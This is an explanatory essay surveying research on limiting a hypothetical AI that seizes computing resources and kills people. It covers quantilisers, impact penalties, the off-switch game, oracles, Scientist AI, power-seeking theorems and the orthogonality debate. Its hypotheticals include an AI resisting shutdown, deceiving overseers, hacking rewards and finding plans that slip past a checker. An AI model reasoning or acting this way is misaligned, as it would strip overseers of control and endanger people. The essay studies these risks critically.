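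Carey found that the guarantee is useful only when the AI's score can overrate a plan but can't underrate it by much. The estimator's score fits this condition because it leaves out the deaths. Carey then tested quantilisers in three simulated games where an AI could earn a high score without doing what its designer wanted. In one, a car that was supposed to reach a finish line got points for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot got points for leaning forward, and in the third, a pinball player could trap the ball between two bumpers. The maximisers exploited the scores in all three games, and the quantilisers did better by the designer's standard. But a quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the hopping game. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game that met the conditions for the guarantee.

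Developers use a close relative of quantilising on language models. In best-of-n sampling, one model writes n answers and a second model picks the one it scores highest. An answer can win only if it is among the n, so best-of-100 makes any answer at most 100 times likelier, the same limit as quantilising from the best 1%. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as n increases, the real quality of the chosen answers typically rises at first and then falls, because the selection begins to favour answers that the scoring model overrates. Hedging, or choosing less aggressively, reduces the damage. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds pessimism to the selection without retraining the scoring model.

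These experiments support the idea that weaker optimisation can give better results, but they concern the quality of answers, not attempts to gain power. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper says weaker optimisation is unlikely to add enough safety to justify its drawbacks, because it would limit all of an agent's planning, including the harmless part.

### Penalties for side effects

Another approach lets the AI maximise but penalises it for changing the world. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed comparing the world in which people switch the AI on with one in which they never did, using a huge number of unrelated measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty would grow with the difference between the two worlds. Seizing every computer would change many of these measurements, and killing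 everyone would change more.

A useful answer also changes the world. If the number is the right dose of a new medicine, publishing it will save patients and move share prices. The designers therefore have to make exceptions for the effects they want, or set the penalty low enough to allow them. If they set the penalty too high, the AI will do nothing.

Turner and colleagues developed a different penalty in 2020, called attainable utility preservation. It penalizes an action according to how much it changes the AI's ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. This directly targets instrumental convergence, since seizing resources would increase the AI's ability to achieve those goals.

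Suppose a takeover would raise the estimator's confidence by 0.0099 and its ability to achieve the other goals by an average of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. Renting a few machines would raise its confidence by 0.005 and its other abilities by 0.001. To score each plan, the estimator multiplies the change in ability by a weight and subtracts the result from the gain in confidence. Any weight between 0.011 and 5 would make the takeover a bad plan and renting a good one, so the designers would have plenty of room for error.

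The penalty restrains the AI only if it measures the right thing. An estimator might largely avoid it by creating a second AI to take the hardware and do the calculation, since its own abilities would hardly change. Turner and colleagues tested their penalty on small agents in grid worlds and in a more complicated game based on Conway's Game of Life. It reduced side effects, but those agents, unlike a language model, couldn't write and launch another program. In the 2017 talk, Soares said that nobody knew how to make a smarter-than-human AI put a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects, even given an arbitrarily large computer.

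### Uncertainty about the goal

If none of these limits works, people might still want to press an off button. Soares considered including the button in the broom's score, so that the broom gets 1 for a full cauldron if nobody presses the button and 1 for suspending itself if somebody does. This gives the broom a strong reason to influence whether anyone presses the button. If an estimator with this kind of score had a 70% chance of finding its number but was certain it could suspend itself, it would try to get its makers to press the button.

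Soares also tried a correction that makes both outcomes equally valuable to the machine. This removes the incentive to tamper with the button, but the machine then behaves as if nobody will ever press it. It would approve a software update that deleted the button's code as useless.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) took another route in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their robot wants whatever its human wants, but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide. Let U be the plan's value to the human, with 0 for switching off. A human who knows U will allow the plan only if U is above zero, so

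value of acting at once = average of U

value of letting the human decide = average of U or 0, whichever is greater

Letting the human decide can't be worth less on average than acting at once. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that a plan is worth 1 and a 10% chance that it is worth −5. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. Letting the human decide is worth 0.9, because the human will stop the plan if it is bad. This is the same reasoning as in Good's theorem, with the human's decision as the free information.

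The advantage of letting the human decide shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, letting them decide is worth 0.9 − 1.4e, which is better than acting if e is below about 36%. But if the robot becomes 99.9% sure that the plan is good, it should defer only to a human who is wrong less than about one time in 200. A robot that learns a lot about people, or wrongly thinks it has, could therefore stop deferring to them.

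Piper's estimator is uncertain about the number but not about its goal, so it lacks the reason to accept a shutdown that uncertainty about its goal could give it. The usual training on human ratings would not be enough to build that uncertainty into a current language model. It typically fits a single scoring model to the ratings and then trains the language model to score well, so it doesn't give the language model a range of possible human wishes to weigh. *The Off-Switch Game* analyzes one robot and one human mathematically and includes no test on a language model.

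### Systems that only answer questions

The estimator's task is to answer a question, so perhaps its makers should allow it to do nothing else. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) thought an AI limited to answering questions, called an oracle, would be safer than one that could act freely, but still dangerous. It might persuade the people who talk to it to give it more freedom, and its makers might be unable to tell a manipulative answer from an honest one. It could also make self-fulfilling predictions.

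Piper's story shows why limiting the AI's output isn't enough. An oracle whose goal is to be right has the same reason to seek more hardware as the estimator. Its makers have blocked the usual ways of getting hardware, but it could use any answer it gives to try another way.

Honesty would help, but training can only go so far in ensuring it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl (2026) studied questions about facts that the human asking them can't see. Correct feedback can give an AI an incentive to answer such questions honestly in some circumstances. But Friedl proved that no training method based only on feedback about an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is perfect. An agent that reports what it believes and one that has learned to give the approved answer may behave identically throughout training. The theorem doesn't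 establish how often training would fail.

A chatbot without access to tools is already close to an oracle, so people have tried this arrangement on a very large scale. It is becoming less common because the leading companies are now building agents that plan and act.

### A predictor without goals

Most of this work on oracles tries to contain a capable agent, while the "Scientist AI" proposal tries to avoid creating one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to work out the probability of an answer. In a later overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, the means of affecting the world. Piper's estimator has all three, while Scientist AI is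 meant to have a great deal of intelligence and very little of the other two.

The 2025 paper claims that training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data and the starting assumptions, and that more compute should bring the system closer to it. This should make Scientist AI both more accurate and safer, whereas the paper cites evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as their training compute grows. If this is right, somebody could get the estimator's extra confidence by giving the predictor a larger computer, and the predictor would have no incentive to take one.

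According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a formal safety case, which is the paper by Bengio and colleagues on honest predictors.

In that paper, Bengio and colleagues answer the objection that accurate prediction is a goal like any other and could lead a capable system to seek resources, which is essentially Piper's story. They reply that their training compares candidate predictors only on how well they explain a fixed set of data, and ignores the consequences of using a prediction. A predictor gets no credit during training for accuracy it would gain later by seizing hardware, so training does not directly select for predictors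 that would do this.

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the chance of this:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If untrained predictors are grouped by how well they fit the data, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion.

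R could be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to misjudge 100 crucial replies to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, only one in 10^20,000 makes them all. But they warn that the theorem doesn't assume independence. If a single flaw caused all 10,000 mistakes, one predictor in 100 would make them all.

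Nobody can yet calculate C or R directly. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small. The paper also gives requirements, but no finished algorithm, for an essential component that would label the training text. With these labels, "a blogger wrote that the bridge is safe" would count as evidence about the blogger, not as a fact about the bridge. The paper leaves experiments to future work, so the safety case is an argument about a design, with no results yet from a full-scale system.

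Honesty also remains a problem. The predictor must support its answers with statements in ordinary language and give each a probability, which makes a false step harder to hide, but Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could hold beliefs it can't put into words. Self-fulfilling predictions also remain a problem in another part of the system. The predictor can estimate what would happen after each possible announcement, but Heitzig points out that separate code still has to choose between several announcements that would each come true if made. The safety case requires that code to follow written rules that people can inspect.

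Gwern Branwen made a more practical criticism in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that agents will outperform systems that only answer questions, partly because an agent can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. When a number is hard to estimate, those choices can matter more than the amount of hardware. The 2025 paper answers that a predictor can help to design experiments without being an agent, and that if companies build agents anyway, the predictor can serve as a guardrail. The agent would submit each plan to the predictor, which would estimate the probability of harm and block the plan if the probability was too high. An estimator with this guardrail could still propose to take the world's computers, but the plan would go ahead only if the predictor badly misjudged it or the estimator found a way around the check.

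## Do most other goals lead to the same plan?

Few people would want a machine whose only goal is to be more certain of one number, so the estimator would matter little as an example if its plan suited no other goal. Writers use stories like Piper's because they expect machines with very different goals to seek resources too, and perhaps fight for them. Several researchers have tried to prove this mathematically. Their critics mostly accept the mathematics but argue that it supports a much weaker conclusion than the one the story depends on.

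### Three claims about resources

Discussions of power-seeking often run together three claims:

1. More resources would help with most goals.
2. Most capable agents would try to get more resources.
3. Most capable agents would try to get all the resources there are, whatever the cost to others.

A weather service and a film studio would both do better work with more computers. Both rent computers until another machine isn't worth the price, and neither would kill its neighbours to get a larger data centre.

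The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claims in much the same way. When Bostrom states instrumental convergence, he moves in a single sentence from what would help agents to what they are likely to pursue. Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals. Money would help with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that pursuing something has drawbacks. Being a billionaire might help Gallow a great deal, but trying to become one would take too much time and would probably fail.

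Piper's ending is an example of the third claim, and the best-known proofs are about something closer to the second.

### Counting goals

Most of the mathematical work builds on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). The paper models the world as a Markov decision process, a set of situations, called states, and actions that move an agent between them. A reward function gives each state a value. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy would earn more reward over time. The paper's theorems describe what optimal policies have in common across most reward functions.

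Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to a room it can never leave. The right path leads to a junction where it can choose among three such rooms. We don't know the robot's goal, so we draw a value for each of the four rooms independently from the same distribution. The robot is patient, so only the value of its final room matters. It should go left only if the left-hand room is the best of the four. Each room is equally likely to be the best, so the robot should go right in three-quarters of the draws.

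Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can't affect. γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the agent's patience. The factor in front converts a total into an average per step. If the rooms' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left-hand room has a power of 1/2, because the robot gets whatever that room is worth. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

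The proof doesn't depend on the values being random. Any four different values, say 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways. The left-hand room gets the 10 in six of them, and one of the junction's rooms gets it in the other 18. Swapping the left-hand room's value with that of a room on the right turns any reward function that sends the robot left into one that sends it right. Turner and colleagues generalised this, showing that if one set of possible futures contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as the smaller.

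The result holds only if the two sets of futures match closely enough for the swap to work, and random events that affect only one set can spoil the match. The agent must have no other route to either set, know its situation fully, and choose perfectly. It must also be patient. A robot that cared only about its next step would compare the left-hand room with the junction, and would be as likely to go left as right.

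Being switched off resembles the left-hand room, since a machine that is off usually stays in one state, while a machine that stays on can reach many. In the video game Pac-Man, a player that runs into a ghost reaches a "game over" screen, but one that avoids it can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Under most reward functions, a patient optimal player therefore avoids the ghost, even if its rewards have nothing to do with the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues concluded that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could.

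*Optimal Policies* also conjectured that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". It said that nobody yet understood formally when seeking power leads an agent to take power from others, and that the paper didn't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

Even in their model, more power isn't always better. In one example, the agent can reach three end states from one place, which has a power of 3/4, and only two of them from another, which has a power of 2/3. Going to the first place is a detour unless the agent wants the end state it can't reach from the second, so the less powerful place is the better choice for two-thirds of randomly drawn goals.

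Later writers sometimes go beyond these limits. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems, cites the theorem alongside Bostrom's calculator of pi, then lists hacking, deception and manipulation among the behaviours that such arguments identify. The theorem gives some support for the idea that agents would resist being switched off, but it doesn't show how they would resist or what harm they would accept.

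### Agents that aren't perfect

No real machine chooses perfectly, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, found that a machine doesn't have to choose perfectly to tend to seek power. The tendency depends on retargetability, which means that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the machine from one outcome to another. If each setting that sends the robot left can be matched with three others that send it right, and no setting is counted twice, then at least three times as many settings send it right as left.

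Many kinds of decision-making pass this test. A robot that picks one of the four rooms at random passes, because it goes right 75% of the time whatever its setting. It seeks power in the theorem's sense, although it doesn't want anything. A robot that always goes left fails. Turner and Tadepalli also applied the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari game. They speculated that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, which is plausible because people want general-purpose AI that they can point at many tasks.

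But *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers* also warns against treating the reward function as the trained system's goal. Rewards change a network's internal settings during training, but that doesn't guarantee that the network will try to maximise reward in new situations. For example, a model rewarded for passing a programmer's tests might develop a habit of writing careful code, or of exploiting badly written tests, without caring about the reward itself. Counting reward functions is therefore different from counting the goals that trained systems end up with. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner had already called maximising an objective an unnatural or improper way to think about producing the kind of AI people want.

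### How strong the biases are

Gallow also assumed that nobody knows what the agent wants, but he let it want almost anything. He imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires. Sia can care about how it gets something as well as what it gets. For example, an agent that wants digits of pi might dislike interrupting its calculation to turn people's atoms into computers.

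In a single choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. If the options were to seize the world's computers or leave them alone, Sia would have a 50% chance of choosing each. That chance of seizure would be terrifying, but it would come from our knowing nothing about Sia's desires, not from any tendency of intelligent agents to seize computers.

With more options, or with a series of choices, Gallow did find three biases.

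Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If an act leads to one certain outcome, Sia may love or hate it. If an act could lead to many outcomes, Sia's likes and dislikes partly cancel out, so the act is less likely to be either the best or the worst. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses among three acts that leave different amounts to chance, with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

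Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that commits it to one prize. Keeping them gives it two possible outcomes instead of one. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two-thirds of the time, by the same reasoning as with the rooms.

Finally, Sia prefers acts that allow more choices later. If it can take a prize today or wait and choose from nine others, it will probably wait, because today's prize has only one chance in ten of being its favourite. This bias can be very strong, but it isn't the same as a wish to survive. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette allows more choices later, so Sia is more likely to play it than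 to take the safe option, all else being equal.

Gallow found no general bias towards acquiring resources or technology, or improving one's own mind. For example, a machine that has to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by stopping to do any of these.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a separate objection to the bias towards keeping desires. They argue that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. A reader quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the paper thought AIs would plausibly judge the future by their present values, partly because people roughly do and current AIs seem to do so a bit too. Piper's story works only if the estimator judges the future this way.

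Gallow concluded that the three biases don't by themselves support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. An outcome can be more likely than an alternative and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. Gallow also proved that when Sia chooses between n acts, it has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of choosing any given one. If one of three acts is a takeover, the chance of a takeover is at least 25%. With 31 acts, the minimum is only about one in a billion. The proof gives only a minimum, so the real chance could be much higher.

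### Adding risks and costs

In the example of the four rooms, the robot reaches the junction for free. Takeovers can fail and can do harm. To allow for failure, suppose the robot reaches the junction with probability q and otherwise ends up with 0, the worst possible value. The best of the three rooms is worth 3/4 on average, so if the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1,

share of robots that go right = 3q/4

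The share falls below half when the chance of success, q, is under two-thirds. With k rooms behind the junction, the share is qk/(k + 1), so adding rooms raises it, but never above q. The next table also includes robots that are sure to reach the junction but lose something by going there.

| Cost of going right | Share that go right, with 3 rooms at the junction | With 1 million rooms |
|---|---|---|
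| None | 75% | Almost 100% |
| Half the attempts end with 0 | 38% | Just under 50% |
| A certain loss of 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| A certain loss of 0.5 | 27% | 50% |

The junction is equally useful in every row, but robots are less willing to go there as they lose more by doing so. The loss could be the value a robot places on not harming people. A robot with random desires might just as easily enjoy harming them, so these rows only describe robots that have some reason not to.

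Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He defines power as the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If a new position lets an agent do everything it could before and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it than not. If the position improves its abilities in every direction, an agent that maximises expected utility will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute could improve an agent's abilities in this way.

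This is partly a reply to Gallow, who pointed out that power can be defined in a way that guarantees it is useful. If power means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so is the ability to dance the Macarena without giving anything up. Tarsney answers that his results aren't empty, because they show that agents would give something up to gain power. The results also cover more specific goals, such as gathering information. Free information never takes an option away, since an agent can ignore it, so Good's theorem on the value of evidence fits into the same framework.

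Tarsney also proved that no ranking of all positions by power can predict what an unknown agent will choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it can rule one out | If it can raise one to 1/2 |
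|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with any of three outcomes | 100% | 83% |
| Satisfied with only one | 33% | 50% |

The harder an agent is to satisfy, the more it wants control over the best outcome rather than protection from the worst. The same can be true of an AI that estimates a number. If it needs only 99% confidence, it may care most about keeping the computers it has, but it has more reason to take risks to get new ones if it wants an ever narrower margin of error.

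Tarsney expects convergence to predict more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Most agents that maximise expected utility would be tempted by such power, unless they were already doing very well or had to give up a great deal to get it. Convergence may predict little in a world of many powerful agents, where a bid for power is risky and means giving up other good things. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be more than enough to worry about, so a weak bias towards power-seeking can still be a concern.

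### What counts as one outcome

The counting argument depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad shows this with Dreamland, a large set of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose the robot at the fork also has a third path, leading to a Dreamland of 96 rooms. If it values every room independently, its favourite of the hundred rooms is in Dreamland 96% of the time.

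A sensible agent would probably treat the 96 rooms as nearly the same, because few goals depend on how they differ. The rooms should therefore count as closer to one draw than to 96. The alternative, that the theorem really predicts behaviour, seems less plausible, and would mean that people could keep most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. But if counting the rooms is a mistake, counting all the states a machine could reach by staying on may be just as misleading. Working computers can lead to outcomes that differ in more important ways, but deciding how many of those differences matter takes some knowledge of what agents want.

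Thorstad also objects to swapping values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes someone who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have been that person. If he adds blackmail and murder, three of the four acts are crimes, yet he is no more likely to commit one. An AI's values will similarly depend on its training, which the theorem leaves out.

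Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this, noting that their count gives every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight, although some may be much more likely than others in practice. They acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warned that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem can't establish how hard, because it doesn't model how designers choose reward functions.

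### What the results mean for the estimator

The theorems are about agents whose goals are unknown, but the estimator's makers know its goal, so they can compare its plans directly. If someone learned that the favourite room of the robot at the fork was on the left, they would no longer expect it to go right just because most robots do. Similarly, an estimator looking for the first prime above 10^300 needs only a laptop, regardless of what most agents would do with a data centre.

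Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the general thesis also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that existing accounts don't support a dangerous version of the thesis. This is less of a problem for the estimator, because a proper scoring rule assigns a value to any result.

Gallow's results are also compatible with the story. Sia may dislike taking computers, but the estimator has no preference about how it becomes confident, so free hardware is at least harmless to it and often useful. If its makers gave it a different number that was also hard to calculate, it would still want more hardware. The story therefore extends to other hard questions, but not to all possible goals.

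The main theorem doesn't easily account for hardware, because an optimal agent already chooses the best action in every state and never needs a computer to work out what to do. An appendix to *Optimal Policies* comes closer by defining a version of power for agents that know only some of their options. In its example, an agent starts by acting at random, then learns how to reach three end states, and eventually all five. If the end states' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its power rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 5/6. Computers could help an agent improve its policy in this way, which would be useful for a great many goals. The gains shrink, though, and learning to reach the last two end states adds only a third as much power as learning to reach the first three.

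Tarsney acknowledges that treating compute as an all-purpose resource is also an idealisation. Compute helps when an agent is limited by how much thinking it can do, but an agent that has to deliver milk may need a van more. Compute is therefore useful for many goals, but how useful varies enormously. Whether an agent would try to get more then depends on the price, and the estimator could rent a lot of hardware before taking more by force became attractive.

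None of this mathematics includes a step in which the agent kills anyone. Tarsney notes that one agent can gain power without another losing it. For example, if friends are ordering pizza and each would happily go along with anyone else's suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings. Computers are different, because a chip working on the estimator's number can't also run a hospital's records, but an agent can take a chip without killing its owner.

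Gallow doubts that an agent's preference for keeping its options open would favour human extinction. People might threaten the agent's future choices, but they also create situations in which it has choices to make. A plan to wipe them out might also leave a lot to chance, since its result would depend on how they responded.

A different model comes closer to explaining the deaths. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) describes a 2015 proof by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent divides resources among the regions of a universe. The agent will drain a region it has no preferences about if the resources are worth more elsewhere. The estimator has no preferences about any city on Earth, so it would take a hospital's electricity if that improved the estimate at all and carried no risk.

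In that model, people die because the agent gives no weight to what happens where they live. It would treat an empty desert the same way, so in the proof it has no special reason to kill people. We can't know how often agents would take everything without knowing how much weight their goals give to people. Thorstad objects that the theorems contain almost nothing about the designers who will influence those goals.

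## Would such an AI not know that nobody wanted this?

Many people object that the estimator in Piper's story would have to be both brilliant and obtuse. To seize the world's computers, it would have to predict how engineers, soldiers and governments would react, and probably deceive many of them. An AI that understood people that well would also understand that someone who asks for an estimate doesn't want to die for it.

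A reader discussing *Superintelligence 12* imagined people telling an AI to make ten paperclips without killing anyone or stopping the world from going on as usual, and then do nothing. The reader argued that if the AI can't understand the part about killing, there is no reason to think it can understand "make 10 paperclips".

The objection is that the AI would know what its makers meant and would therefore do it. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares all accept that the AI would know, but not that this knowledge would make it do what they meant.

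### Intelligence without ambition

Pinker's version of the objection, made in 2014, is that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't bring a wish to dominate anyone. He could imagine a human villain deliberately building robots to cause mass destruction, but thought it very unlikely. The villain would need a thirst for pointless murder, a genius for technology and a team of perfectly loyal and competent helpers, and the plot would have to survive detection, betrayal and bad luck.

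In Piper's story, though, the makers want an ordinary estimate and have nothing to hide. The estimator can endanger people without wanting to dominate them.

The argument continued in autumn 2026, when Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander exchanged open letters. According to Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Pinker turned down a live debate as confrontational and listed reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander agreed that live debates are a poor way to find the truth, but called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". In November, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) returned to the relation between intelligence and altruism, and distinguished AI safety from AI doom.

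### Two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) gave the objection a logical form in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reduce the usual case for catastrophe to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and that people would lose control of it. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, so the premises can't be combined to show that AI would lead to catastrophe.

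They argue that an AI would need general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities and more, to escape human control. That includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. A chess program has plenty of instrumental intelligence, but it poses no threat because it has no information about the world beyond the board.

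Müller and Cannon imagine a much improved Go program. In the usual stories, such a program can work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. These thoughts all require it to look beyond the game, yet the stories assume it never thinks that some things are more important than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a small child can see that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and may let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why the program should be able to consider robbing a bank but not whether something matters more than winning. The estimator similarly goes from a number to considering how to overpower every government on Earth.

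Müller and Cannon consider two ways to rescue the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so the AI has nothing to discover by reflecting, but then people who call human extinction a risk are only expressing their own preferences. The second is that the AI might realise its goal is wrong but feel no motivation to change it. Müller and Cannon think anyone who relies on either assumption has to defend it. They accept that a purely instrumental system could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, and they say they may have made a mistake.

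### Understanding a wish and sharing it

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, defends the argument for catastrophe in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its goal, but replies that it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. Omohundro expected agents to protect their goals for the same reason. The estimator would therefore almost always keep its goal. If an AI did give up its number for something worthier, the number was never its only final goal.

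Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a statement from coming to believe it. A cleverer mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the statement is false. The Go program can consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. But if utility means games won, and killing them wouldn't change the number of wins, the claim is false and an intelligent program will reject it.

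Häggström imagines an exception in which a stronger AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find if the maximiser refuses, and promises to maintain a heap the size of Mount Kebnekaise, containing 10^17 paperclips, if it obeys. The maximiser changes its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips. People could make the estimator a similar offer, but only if they were strong enough to carry out the threat.

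Häggström leaves open the possibility that there are objective moral truths that would change an AI's goal once it understood them, but he thinks the argument for catastrophe is still worth taking seriously. His reply to Müller and Cannon works well for an agent that judges everything by a single final goal. But humans, as he says himself, often don't know what their final goals are and try out various ones until something suits them. A machine that was similarly unclear about its goals might well change them after reflection.

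A person can also understand what somebody wanted without wanting it too. For example, a MIRI research agenda notes that people do not start to hate contraceptives when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for reproduction.

Suppose two AIs are both 99.9% sure that their makers would object to a takeover. The first is the estimator, which would gain 0.0099 in confidence from a successful takeover, as in the earlier example. The objection matters to it only because the makers might try to stop it. The second AI wants to do what its makers want. It values the takeover at 0.0099 if they would approve and at −1 if they would object, so it would go ahead only if it were more than 99% sure of their approval. The two AIs understand people equally well, but only the second treats that understanding as a reason not to kill them. The estimator would use it to predict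 who will resist and what to hide from them.

This reply assumes that the makers fixed a goal narrower than the one they meant. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained how that could happen in his essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Programmers write a goal for an early version of the AI, when neither they nor the machine understands human values very well. The AI later comes to understand those values perfectly, but it still pursues the goal it started with. The programmers can't just tell the early version to adopt better values once it is clever enough, because they would have to write that instruction in code too, and the machine wouldn't yet know what they meant by "better".

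So the reply is most convincing if an AI learns to understand language only when it is already close to being dangerous. People at MIRI expected something like that. In 2010, Yudkowsky approved of someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early.

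### The dispute over language models

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and they usually interpret a request the way the person meant it. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to estimate the population of Lagos doesn't have to tell it not to kill anyone.

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should have changed minds at MIRI. He agreed that its researchers always expected a superintelligent AI to understand human values. But he said they also expected those values to be hard to specify. Specifying them means producing a function that people can use to find out how good or bad any outcome is, whereas an AI that merely understood them might lie about them or keep quiet. Barnett thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was on its way to providing such a function. People could ask it to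 tell good outcomes from bad ones, and its answers were approaching the reliability of an average person's.

Barnett supported his reading of MIRI with MIRI's own stories. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building. Throwing her out of the building might grant the wish, because the wish doesn't mention that she should survive unharmed. Soares called the tale of the overflowing cauldron "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. The MIRI agenda describes a hypothetical system that tries to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. In each case, someone leaves an important part of what they want out of the goal, as the estimator's makers do.

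Soares answered that the hard part had always been making an AI care about human values, since it could learn what they are from Wikipedia and from watching people. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his essay on wishes, saying that the essay is about how complex human values are. He considers this complexity relevant to what an AI would have to want, but not to what a superintelligence could understand.

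Barnett replied in the comments that a reliable function for rating outcomes would still make the task easier, because the AI would only have to care about that function. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI's wants, because something physical has to represent it. If a person presses a button to show approval, for example, the AI might find that it could drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett, however, expected people to stay in control of the supervision, partly because judging work is usually easier than producing it, and partly because they could get help from tools that aren't agents.

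Barnett's argument weakens Piper's story as she told it. The makers of an estimator no longer have to list everything they care about, because a language model can check each plan and reject any that people would hate. But they still have to build an agent that obeys the check, and the check has to withstand a planner that may be much cleverer than the language model. If the planner searches through enough plans, it may find one that the checker wrongly approves, much as best-of-n sampling can favour answers that a scoring model overrates.

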